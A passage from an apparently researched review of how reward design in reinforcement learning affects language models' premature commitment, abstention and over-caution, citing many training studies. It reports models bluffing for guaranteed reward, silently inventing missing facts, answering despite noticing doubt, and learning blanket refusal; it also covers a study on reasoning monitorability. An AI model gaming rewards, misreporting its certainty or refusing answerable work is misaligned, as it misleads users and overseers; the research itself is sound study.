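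### Medical text written after the diagnosis

Another rival explanation is that models learn to commit early from medical text, before any reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues note that published case reports are written after the diagnosis is known, and that editors select them for their teaching value. A report's author can leave out the false leads and keep the details that turned out to matter. A model trained on many such reports may learn that the first striking detail usually points to the answer.

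Hospital records can have the same problem. Wu and colleagues found that the history in a discharge summary, which should describe how the patient was before admission, often states the diagnosis, so they had a language model rewrite each history as it would have looked on arrival. Patients also don't always arrive with the textbook complaint. In about a fifth of the study's cases, triage staff recorded a complaint such as breathlessness, palpitations or weakness, and chest pain appeared as the main complaint only in later notes.

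If hindsight in the text causes early commitment, models should commit early in medicine even before any reinforcement learning, and more so than in fields whose records show work in progress, such as software bug reports. The errors should also be concentrated in patients whose first symptoms resemble a classic case of the wrong disease. By contrast, a habit learned from checkable rewards should appear in any field where the model lacks information. Training on notes in the order clinicians wrote them would address hindsight without changing the reward. None of these studies trained a model that way, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

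### Evidence that arrives over several turns

The best-measured rival cause was studied in tasks unrelated to medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 instructions into pieces, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving elementary mathematics problems. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

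A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The researchers ran 15 models through more than 200,000 simulated conversations without telling them that information would arrive gradually. The models' performance was on average 39% lower than when they received the full instruction at once. When they received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

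Laban and Hayashi trace part of the loss to models that proposed full solutions too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their earlier attempts. In clinical terms, premature closure led to anchoring. A wrong attempt didn't end the conversation, so the model could have corrected itself. When a final message repeated everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the full instruction at the start.

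Reasoning models also lost performance, with OpenAI's o3 keeping 64.1% of its single-message performance and DeepSeek-R1 keeping 60.8%. But they did no worse than the other models, since all 15 kept between 50.5% and 66.1%. Claude 3 Haiku, which came out before the first reasoning models, kept only 52.4%.

If turn-by-turn conversation is the cause, performance should drop by similar amounts in models with and without RLVR, and should recover when the same evidence comes in one message. If RLVR is the cause, performance should drop more in models trained with it. The results fit the conversation explanation better. The effect of conversation may still depend partly on the training, because the reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Turn-by-turn conversation also can't explain why models guess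 in response to a single message, as those in Handler and colleagues' study did when the right option was missing from a multiple-choice question.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar check on diagnosis by giving each model the patient's whole record at once. Every model improved, but in 45% of the cases that a model had failed when ordering its own tests, it also failed with the full record. Stopping early can't fully explain those failures. Common errors included overdiagnosis and fixing on one abnormal finding, which suggests that the models misread the evidence. The remaining 55% could reflect stopping too soon, ordering the wrong tests or chance variation between attempts. Some do look like premature closure. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically seen only about one of three available measurements of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

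## The view that the terms of the reward decide

On the third view, reinforcement learning has no built-in preference for answering early. If waiting or asking scores well, the model learns to wait or ask. People who hold this view can accept the arithmetic behind the first view, but would add that a different reward would produce a different model. The third view is fairly easy to test, because researchers can change only the reward and keep the model and algorithm the same.

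### Putting a price on wrong answers

The simplest change is a penalty for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −*c* and "I don't know" 0. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

expected score for answering = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Answering beats abstaining when the expected score is above 0, which happens when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With *c* = 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with *c* = 3, only when it is more than 75% sure. If *c* = 3 and the leading diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, naming it would score −1 on average, so the model should withhold it.

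The penalty also makes further tests more valuable. In the earlier example of three candidate diagnoses, a free test raised the chance of being right from 50% to 90%, which was worth 0.4 under the plain reward. With *c* = 3, answering after the test is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, compared with −1 for answering immediately and 0 for abstaining. The model should therefore order the test even if developers deduct up to 0.6 for the extra turn.

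However, this formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the man with the painful foot had a 15% chance of arterial disease and otherwise had neuropathy, "neuropathy" would clear the 75% threshold, even though he could lose his leg if that diagnosis was wrong. To make a model abstain at 85%, *c* has to be above about 5.7, and then the model would also abstain when a patient is 80% likely to have a cold. A reward that penalized each mistake according to its harm would avoid this, and would amount to the decision analysis described earlier, but someone would have to assign a number to each harm.

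### Two rewards with the same average

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested how well arithmetic of this kind predicts the results of training. In one experiment, a model reads a short program and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker runs the program to confirm this. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the model gets a fixed reward *b* whenever it says "correct". A confirmed bug earns *r*.

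When the program does have a bug, the model can bluff and collect *b* for certain, or it can look for a failing input and collect *r* with probability *p*, its success rate at finding one. Looking is worth *pr* on average, so training should favor it when:

*pr*/*b* > 1

One of their models had a success rate of 0.735. With *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.51, looking was worth about 0.375 (0.735 × 0.51), and the ratio of that value to *b* was 1.25. Saying "correct" after too little searching is the closest thing in these experiments to premature closure.

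Bottman and Oblomkov call one verdict "honest" in each of their three settings, but its meaning varies.

| Setting | Cases that matter | Honest verdict | Verdict with guaranteed pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | Programs with a bug | "Buggy", with a failing input | "Correct" |
| Logic puzzles | Goals that don't follow from the given facts and rules | "Underivable", with a list of everything that does follow | "Derivable", without a valid proof |
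| School mathematics | All problems | A numerical answer | "I don't know" |

In school mathematics, the honest behavior is to answer, and the failure is to falsely claim not to know the answer. School mathematics therefore tests for excessive caution, the opposite of premature closure.

They trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters using GRPO without its division by the standard deviation, a step that would move the threshold. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the relevant cases. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. For runs that started below 1, the outcome depended on something the ratio does not include.

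To show this, they compared the checker with a lottery that ignored whether the supporting evidence was valid. The lottery gave *r* for any honest verdict with probability equal to the model's success rate before training, so the two rewards had the same average at the start. They trained four models with each reward on the easier logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95. All four models trained with the checker drifted toward bluffing, then recovered and ended with honest verdicts in 68% to 85% of cases, compared with 1% or less for each model trained with the lottery.

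The results differed because the checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at making them. Its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. The lottery rewarded bad attempts as often as good ones, so it didn't train the model to improve. The "race" in the title is between attempts getting better and bluffs replacing them. Bluffs replaced attempts even with the checker when the ratio was 0.80.

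These results support the view that reward design matters a great deal, but they count against the strong claim that the reward alone decides what a model learns. That also depends partly on what the model could already do. On harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov gave the same reward to two versions of a model, one of which had already been trained with a reward given only for valid evidence. After 160 steps, the version without this earlier training gave the honest verdict in 20% to 47% of cases across three runs, and the version with it in 78% to 82%.

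Raising the reward for the honest verdict has risks too. At a ratio of 3, two models trained on computer programs caught 93% and 87% of the buggy ones, up from about 65%. But they also called about half of the correct programs buggy, compared with 20% and 26% before training. They had partly just learned to answer "buggy" more often. This hardly happened at a ratio of 2. Too large a reward for finding a serious disease might teach a model to overdiagnose in the same way.

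The same spillover can mislead a developer who stops training too soon. At a ratio of 1.25, early training on the correct programs led one model to label every program correct, so the share of bugs it caught fell from 66% to zero. By the end of training, that share had recovered to 39%.

### A blanket habit of caution

The experiment on school mathematics used the penalty rule from above, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*c* for a wrong answer. The small model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. The rule therefore predicts a switch from answering to abstaining at *c* = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. Before training, the model said "I don't know" to 2% of a separate set of 500 problems.

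| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Share of "I don't know" after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

The switch came slightly later than the rule predicts. With a penalty of 2.93, the model's accuracy rose above the required 75% during training, so it was right to keep answering.

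But the models were supposed to apply the rule to each question separately, and they mostly didn't learn to. With the highest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With the lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems it usually got wrong. Only the model trained with a penalty of 2.93 was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had found hard and 1% of the rest. A medical model that always abstained would avoid premature closure, but it would be useless because it would refer every patient to someone else. These were short runs of a very small model, and a more capable one might be more selective.

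### Credit for noticing what is missing

A more targeted approach is to mix incomplete questions into training and reward the model for recognizing them. *Abstain-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained first on worked examples and then with GRPO. When a question was complete, a right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. When it was incomplete, "I don't know" scored 0.3, plus another 0.7 if a second model judged that the response correctly explained what was missing.

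The trained model declined 68.1% of incomplete questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named the missing information for 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on complete questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%, although it wrongly declined slightly more of them.

The results depended on which questions and penalties the training included, as we would expect under the third view. When trained without incomplete questions, the model declined only 4.4% of them in testing. When trained without the penalty for declining complete questions, it declined 82.4% of the incomplete ones but also 36.2% of the complete ones. However, the original model declined 59.2% of incomplete questions when its prompt included five worked examples, only one of which was incomplete. So it already had much of the ability, and training mainly made it use that ability without examples in the prompt.

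A model can also identify in its reasoning that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by having another model read both the reasoning and the final answer. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model identified that information was missing in 45.3% of incomplete questions but declined to answer only 18.6% of them. Handler and colleagues saw similar behavior when models identified a child's likely appendicitis but still wrote the discharge notes.

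Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to write a verdict on whether the question is answerable before solving it. If the verdict is no, the model must stop and decline. The reward gives points for following this format, acting on the verdict, and giving a right answer or a justified refusal, with a small adjustment for length. They compared it with plain GRPO, which gave credit for right answers and justified refusals but didn't require a verdict first.

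| Model and training | Noticed missing information | Declined to answer | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With plain GRPO | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| 30 billion parameters, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With plain GRPO | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

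Judge-Then-Solve nearly closed the gap between noticing that a question is incomplete and declining to answer it, but it lowered accuracy somewhat. The larger model still missed more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, and a reward for consistency can't help when the model hasn't noticed a problem. The training questions were mainly mathematical. The test questions included a medical set, MedIQ, but these figures average over all the sets. The method also makes the model commit at the start to a verdict on whether the question can be answered, so it could miss an omission that only becomes apparent halfway through the working.

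Both rewards have a more basic limitation for diagnosis. On a complete question, "I don't know" scores −1 and a wrong guess scores 0, so a model with no idea of the answer should still guess. A doctor may need to recognize that a fact is missing or admit that they can't interpret the facts they have, but training with these rewards teaches a model to do the first and discourages the second.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models usually noticed missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Their SURE reward discourages this:

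score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if correct, 0 if not) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

*n* is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and *k* is the position of the first one that mentions missing information. A justified refusal counts as correct. If a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and refuses after sentence 40, it scores 0.625. If it refuses after sentence 12 instead, it scores about 0.92.

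They trained three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. On average, the share of unanswerable questions that the models declined rose by roughly 15 to 18 percentage points, even though their reasoning became 44% shorter. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 under a simple penalty for length. Training on the same mixture of questions with just the reward for correct behavior also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The credit for declining therefore seems to explain much of the improvement in abstention, while the extra term mainly removed wasted reasoning.

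### Credit for asking

In a consultation, declining to answer is usually a poor response to missing information, because the model could ask for it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this preference for asking over declining into the reward in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. Their method, ACA-RL, scores responses to incomplete problems on five levels.

| Response to an incomplete problem | Score |
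|---|---|
| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 |
| Gives the answer as a formula containing the unknown | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 |
| Silently invents the missing information | −1.0 |

They made incomplete problems from complete ones by mapping out the steps of each solution, then removing a fact it depended on or making that fact vague. About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. They compared ACA-RL with PPO that rewarded only right answers, and with training that gave credit for "I don't know". They tested the models on a separate set of 274 incomplete problems, and another model sorted the responses into the five levels.

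| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Right answers only | Credit for "I don't know" | ACA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 8.7 | 48.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.2 | 5.3 | 49.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 6.2 | 51.3 | 53.6 |

This comparison partly supports both the first and third views. Rewarding only right answers made the two Qwen models much worse at handling missing information, but not the Llama model, which was already very poor at it. Reinforcement learning that gave credit for better responses raised all three models' scores well above where they started. Qwen3-8B was only slightly less accurate on a set of school mathematics problems after ACA-RL (91.5%) than after training on right answers alone (93.9%).

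The models that Tong and colleagues rewarded only for right answers also trained only on complete problems, so this comparison can't separate the effect of a bad reward from that of a lack of training on problems with missing facts. The test also scores answers on the same scale as the training reward, which favors ACA-RL over the method that gives credit only for declining.

On two outside sets of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B refused slightly more often after training on right answers alone than before (74.1% against 72.6% on one set, and 52.1% against 45.8% on the other). Yet its scores on the five-level scale fell sharply on both. This suggests that the model lost its more useful responses, such as asking for the missing fact, more than its willingness to refuse. A test of premature closure that counts only refusals would miss this change.

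The method also does not train the model for a full consultation. The model earned its point for asking questions, but nobody answered them during training, so it never had to use a reply.

### Credit for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues, who found that a reward for right answers worsened calibration on other tasks, proposed a remedy called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer along with its confidence *q*, and scores:

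score = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the model scores best by stating *q* = *p*, and its expected score is then *p*². The reward therefore favors both finding the most likely answer and accurately stating how likely it is. In experiments, RLCR kept accuracy about the same as the plain reward did and improved calibration on both the training task and unfamiliar tasks.

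In principle, this reward also gives a model more reason to wait. In the example with three diagnoses, the expected reward is 0.5² = 0.25 for answering at once and 0.9² = 0.81 for answering after the test. The test therefore adds 0.56, compared with 0.4 under the plain reward. But Damani and colleagues trained on questions where the model had nothing further to request. *p*² is also never negative, so RLCR gives a model no reason to withhold an answer. It teaches the model to say "probably neuropathy, 50%", but someone else must decide whether 50% is enough.

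### Training on simulated patients

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to diagnosis itself. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, they trained a model called DiagAgent on simulated patients. The model starts with a patient's complaint and history. At each turn, it either orders an examination or gives a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

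The test results come from a second model, DiagGym, which was trained on hospital records. DiagGym receives the patient's history, the results so far and the final diagnosis, and generates a plausible result for each test DiagAgent orders, including tests the real patient never had. Three physicians and an automated judge rated samples of the simulated results. The automated judge rated 96.9% of DiagGym's sequences free of contradictions, compared with 88.8% for a general-purpose model.

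DiagAgent's reward is a weighted sum of terms for an accurate diagnosis, relevant examinations and a small number of turns. The last term works like the turn penalty discussed earlier, so it could teach premature closure if its weight were too high. The examination term works against this by rewarding useful tests.

In complete simulated consultations based on the same source of records as its training, DiagAgent's diagnostic accuracy was 11.2% higher than the next best model's. On cases from three other sources, its accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 60.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. It scored 50.3 against 39.1 on checklists that physicians had written to judge the steps of an investigation, a considerably larger lead. So reinforcement learning can teach a model to investigate, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the model stops at the right time, because choosing better tests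 would also raise accuracy.

A reward for the final diagnosis alone may cause the opposite of premature closure. According to the paper on SIFT, another approach to training diagnostic models, such a reward produces indiscriminate testing. That would follow from the earlier argument about free evidence.

In the case of the painful foot, whether testing scores better than an immediate diagnosis depends heavily on the penalty for the test. Suppose the man has either arterial disease or neuropathy, a test would show which, and the model scores 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for the wrong one. The table compares the expected score for testing with the expected score for naming neuropathy immediately.

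| Charge for the test | 15% chance of arterial disease | 1% chance of arterial disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test (1.00 against 0.85) | Test (1.00 against 0.99) |
| 0.02 | Test (0.98 against 0.85) | Stop (0.98 against 0.99) |
| 0.2 | Stop (0.80 against 0.85) | Stop (0.80 against 0.99) |

With the harms assumed earlier, testing was right at 15% and wrong at 1%, so only the middle penalty leads to the right behavior. Having no penalty for testing leads to overtesting and a large one to premature closure, although the algorithm and the checkable answer are the same in all three rows. This is probably the clearest argument for the third view. The reward may have to be precise, however, and the right penalty would differ between tests and diseases.

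### Whether simulated patients count as open-ended

Unlike in ordinary question sets, the model in DiagAgent's task decides what to investigate and when it has enough information. The task is still closed in other ways. Each patient has a recorded diagnosis that determines the score, and the simulator has access to it when it writes the results. The model can't wait a week to see whether pain spreads, try a treatment or send the patient to a specialist.

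The recorded diagnosis may also be wrong. Suppose one of the man's early visits had become a training case. The record would list neuropathy, and a simulator given that label might well generate a normal result for the arteries. An agent that named neuropathy immediately would then get the full reward, plus a bonus for speed. Hospital records usually rest on more evidence than a single clinic visit, so this may be uncommon in DiagAgent's data. But when the original clinician settled on a diagnosis too early and nobody caught the error, this training would reward the model for repeating it.

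Methods that reward noticing missing information have a similar problem. Tong and colleagues knew which problems were incomplete because they had removed facts from them. In a real consultation, nobody can label in advance when the evidence will be sufficient. The point *t*\* that Feng and colleagues marked in published cases could serve as a training signal, but only for cases already solved and only relative to a fixed list of alternatives.

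## What training experiments show about early commitment

The claim that training on checkable tasks produces early commitment is easier to test than the claims about diagnosis. Researchers can measure how readily a model commits to an answer, train it with RLVR and measure it again. If nothing else changed, the training caused any difference. Few published comparisons isolate the effect of RLVR this way. Many compare a reasoning model with a chat model from the same family, but the two usually differ in several kinds of training. Others compare a finished model with thinking mode on and off, which involves no training.

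### One model at each stage of its training

Kirichenko and colleagues made a fairly clean comparison without training a model, using copies of Tülu 3 that the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, published from each stage of training. The developers started with a version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text, then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The last stage, RLVR, used PPO with checkable rewards on mathematics and on instructions a program can verify. Each copy continues from the one before, so a change between the last two comes from RLVR.

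AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some omit a fact needed to answer them. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They scored each model by the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. A second language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

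On most kinds of question, both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Tülu models abstained more after fine-tuning and preference training, then less after RLVR. This is good evidence that RLVR reduced abstention, though it comes from a single developer's training recipe.

The pattern was different for questions with missing facts, the closest in the test to an unfinished diagnosis. On these, abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. They also tested ten well-known models, nearly all of them ordinary chat models, and found that they almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions. So even without RLVR, a model may guess when a patient's details are missing.

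### Models that copied another model's reasoning

The best-known number from AbstentionBench, an average drop of 24% in abstention, is weaker evidence about RLVR than it looks. It comes from comparing two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the chat models they were built from. The developers fine-tuned both reasoning models on step-by-step reasoning traces written by another model and used no reinforcement learning for reasoning.

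The drop could still be an indirect effect of RLVR. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, and a model that learns to imitate R1's text may also imitate its readiness to answer. But traces with few examples of a model declining to answer could cause the same drop, however the model that wrote them was trained, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

More reasoning did not reliably make s1.1 or OpenAI's o1 better at abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems improved, but its abstention stayed about the same on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for o1 were mixed across levels of reasoning effort.

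When the judge read the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, it often found doubt that was missing from the answers. The models still answered definitely, often after inventing the missing fact. Gu and colleagues measured the same gap between noticing that information is missing and declining to answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain narrowed the gap for both reasoning and chat models, with little increase in needless abstention. The models evidently had some unused ability to abstain, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem.

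### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all answerable. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Then they compared how often the models refused unanswerable questions before and after training.

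Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable school mathematics problems before training and 8% afterwards. Most models refused fewer than a fifth of the questions before training, so the relative drops, some of 80% or more, are larger than the drops in percentage points.

In one problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem said that the integers start with 1, which makes it solvable. The model was given a version without that fact, which has many solutions. After ordinary RLVR, it assumed that there had been 18 numbers and answered 37. Its working was mostly correct, and the final answer didn't reveal the assumption.

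This experiment isolates RLVR better than a comparison of finished models, because the same model went through one known stage of training. Like Tülu's training, it used PPO, so GRPO's division can't be the whole cause. However, refusing earned no reward and the training problems were all complete, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. Shi and colleagues also counted only an exact "I don't know" as a refusal, so a model that asked for the missing fact would have scored the same as one that invented it.

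They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing those. The table gives refusal rates after training.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary RLVR | Mathematics, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary RLVR | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
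| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The factual questions included "where are all aliens located?", and nothing like them appeared in training. So a habit learned from mathematics carried over to another subject, and presumably the opposite habit could too. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Every factual question in the test was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to refuse anything other than mathematics would have scored just as well.

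Within mathematics, the models did remain selective. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable school problems fell only from 90% to 88%. Most other losses were 5 points or less, though they reached 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Gu and colleagues, who trained on incomplete questions with a different reward, found no loss on hard mathematics.

The share of unanswerable problems a model needs in training seems to vary. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but refused about 90% of the time when 30% were. Tong and colleagues found that a 10% share had a weaker effect on how their model handled missing information, and chose 30% to balance that effect against accuracy.

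### Replications on newer models

The drop that Tong and colleagues found in two Qwen3 models nearly replicates the earlier result on a newer generation. Lee and colleagues (2026) added a useful control in *Omni-Persona*. They gave models photographs, voice clips and short biographies of several people, then asked about someone the model had to identify from a face, a voice or a description. Sometimes that person was not in the material, and the right response was to say so. They trained copies of the same two models either with RLVR or by supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If any further training on this task reduced abstention, both methods should have reduced it.

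| Model and training | Abstained when the person was absent | Abstained when the person was present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, original | 39.6% | 25.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 40.1% | 24.6% |
| RLVR | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion parameters, original | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 20.1% | 15.9% |
| RLVR | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Only RLVR made a large difference, and it reduced needless abstentions along with necessary ones. Judging by the gap between the columns, the models' ability to tell when abstaining was necessary hardly changed. RLVR mostly made them more willing to answer regardless of the evidence, as one would expect from a reward that counts abstaining as failure. Oh and colleagues attribute the effect to their reward design rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

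Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and chat versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The chat versions were better at recognizing unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The reasoning versions showed the opposite pattern, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. That may well be true, but the design can't separate the effects of RLVR from those of imitation, and one of the six reasoning models was another R1 Distill.

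People recruited online also answered a small set of the questions. The 83 who passed an attention check recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. They spent about as long on these as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write more when they should have abstained. The people had a small advantage because they had seen an example of each type first.

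Experiments that vary only the amount of thinking give less consistent results. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models abstain when they can consult retrieved documents, and covers 13 models with a switchable thinking mode. With thinking switched on, six Qwen3 models abstained correctly 11.6 percentage points more often on average, and the other seven 11.6 points less often. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as a request involving an object that isn't there. The model abstained less as its reasoning effort increased. These tests don't change a model's parameters, so they provide evidence about the effects of longer thinking but little about the effects of training.

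*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports contrary evidence from OLMo 3, a newer model that also has published copies from each training stage. Refusals rose after preference training, and the share of the model's factual claims that had support rose again after RLVR. Factual accuracy is different from noticing that a question is incomplete, but the result suggests that RLVR need not make a model careless in general.

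### When the answer becomes fixed in the reasoning

Abstention tests record whether a model answers. A separate group of experiments looks at when the answer settles within the model's written reasoning.

The best before-and-after comparison is in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and scored its reasoning before and after. To calculate the score, they cut the reasoning short at every token, made the model answer, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means the final answer was about as likely after hardly any of the reasoning as after all of it.

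The score fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1, which means the answer was practically settled before the reasoning began. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the low-scoring tasks, a model trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well, so the reasoning wasn't needed and settling the answer early did little harm. Fine-tuning on a few good examples of reasoning before RLVR raised the scores substantially.

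*Correlation or Causation* (2025) was more favorable to RLVR, finding that it strengthens the causal link between reasoning and answer more than instruction tuning, preference training or imitation of long reasoning does. The choice of tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since Yu and colleagues found both effects within one set of puzzles.

The effects of RLVR also depend on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) planted hints in questions and tested whether a second model could detect from the reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. RLVR often made detection easier, particularly when the training included instruction-following tasks, but training on science questions alone sometimes made it harder. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, and did not find that the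 models relied more on their reasoning after training.

### Premature confidence in a number game

Gai and colleagues measure premature confidence by interrupting a model's reasoning. They first tested whether it went with more logical flaws, using OpenAI's o3-mini to check the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models. On commonsense questions, prematurely confident responses averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for responses in which confidence built up gradually. The differences were much smaller on graduate science questions (2.78 against 2.50) and multi-step reasoning problems (1.14 against 1.05).

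The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it, but the published example is not very convincing. The question was which idea a man named James might *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favor one option and then chose another, as the question required. The checker apparently counted this as a contradiction, so some of the reported flaws may be the checker's mistakes. The overall difference still persisted when DeepSeek-R1 did the checking.

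They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown. At some points in training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the final equation. When they told such a model to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems and made 169 reasoning errors. A normally trained model that had kept its reasoning solved 98 and made two errors. By their measure, 55% of the first model's responses were prematurely confident, compared with 24% of the second's.

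In the Countdown comparison, Gai and colleagues measured how often the interrupted model gave the correct answer, whereas elsewhere they had measured how often it gave its own final answer. A model that never finds the correct answer scores near zero throughout, and the lack of an upward trend counts as premature confidence. The first model failed 41 problems, so failure alone could explain much of its 55%. Among correct responses from a model that wrote out its reasoning, the prematurely confident ones still contained shortcuts about twice as often as the others (13.3% against 6.2%), but this result comes from only 100 problems.

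### Why the effect varies with the task

RLVR does not always lead to premature confidence, and Gai and colleagues propose two factors that determine when it does. *Reasoning utility* is how much accuracy a model gains on a task by working toward its answer gradually. They estimated this by training one copy of a model to build confidence gradually and another to commit early, then comparing their accuracy. *Reasoning accessibility* is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning early in training, before the reward has had much effect.

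Results from four versions of Countdown fit this account. Of the two versions with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility ended with less premature confidence. The other two had similar accessibility, and the one with higher utility ended with less premature confidence. Four tasks are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible because GRPO can't reinforce gradual reasoning that the model almost never produces.

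Hard problems can therefore produce more premature confidence than easy ones. Up to a point, reasoning helps more as problems get harder, but valid reasoning also becomes rarer in the model's early attempts. Diagnosis might be a task where reasoning helps a lot but valid reasoning is rare at first, although nobody has measured either.

Even before reinforcement learning, when Qwen3 models had only their initial training, the share of prematurely confident responses to chemistry questions rose with model size across the 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter versions. It also rose among correct responses. A larger model may know more of the answers without working them out, in which case its early confidence is reasonable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that size made almost no difference to abstention, so early confidence and failure to abstain don't necessarily go together.

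### Rewarding confidence that builds gradually

Gai and colleagues also changed the training to discourage early confidence. They interrupted each attempt at six evenly spaced points, from the start of the reasoning to its end, and recorded the share of correct answers at each, *c*₁ to *c*₆. They then adjusted the attempt's advantage, its weight in GRPO's update:

adjusted advantage = *A* − *η*(0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.1*c*₃ − 0.1*c*₄ − 0.3*c*₅ − 0.5*c*₆)

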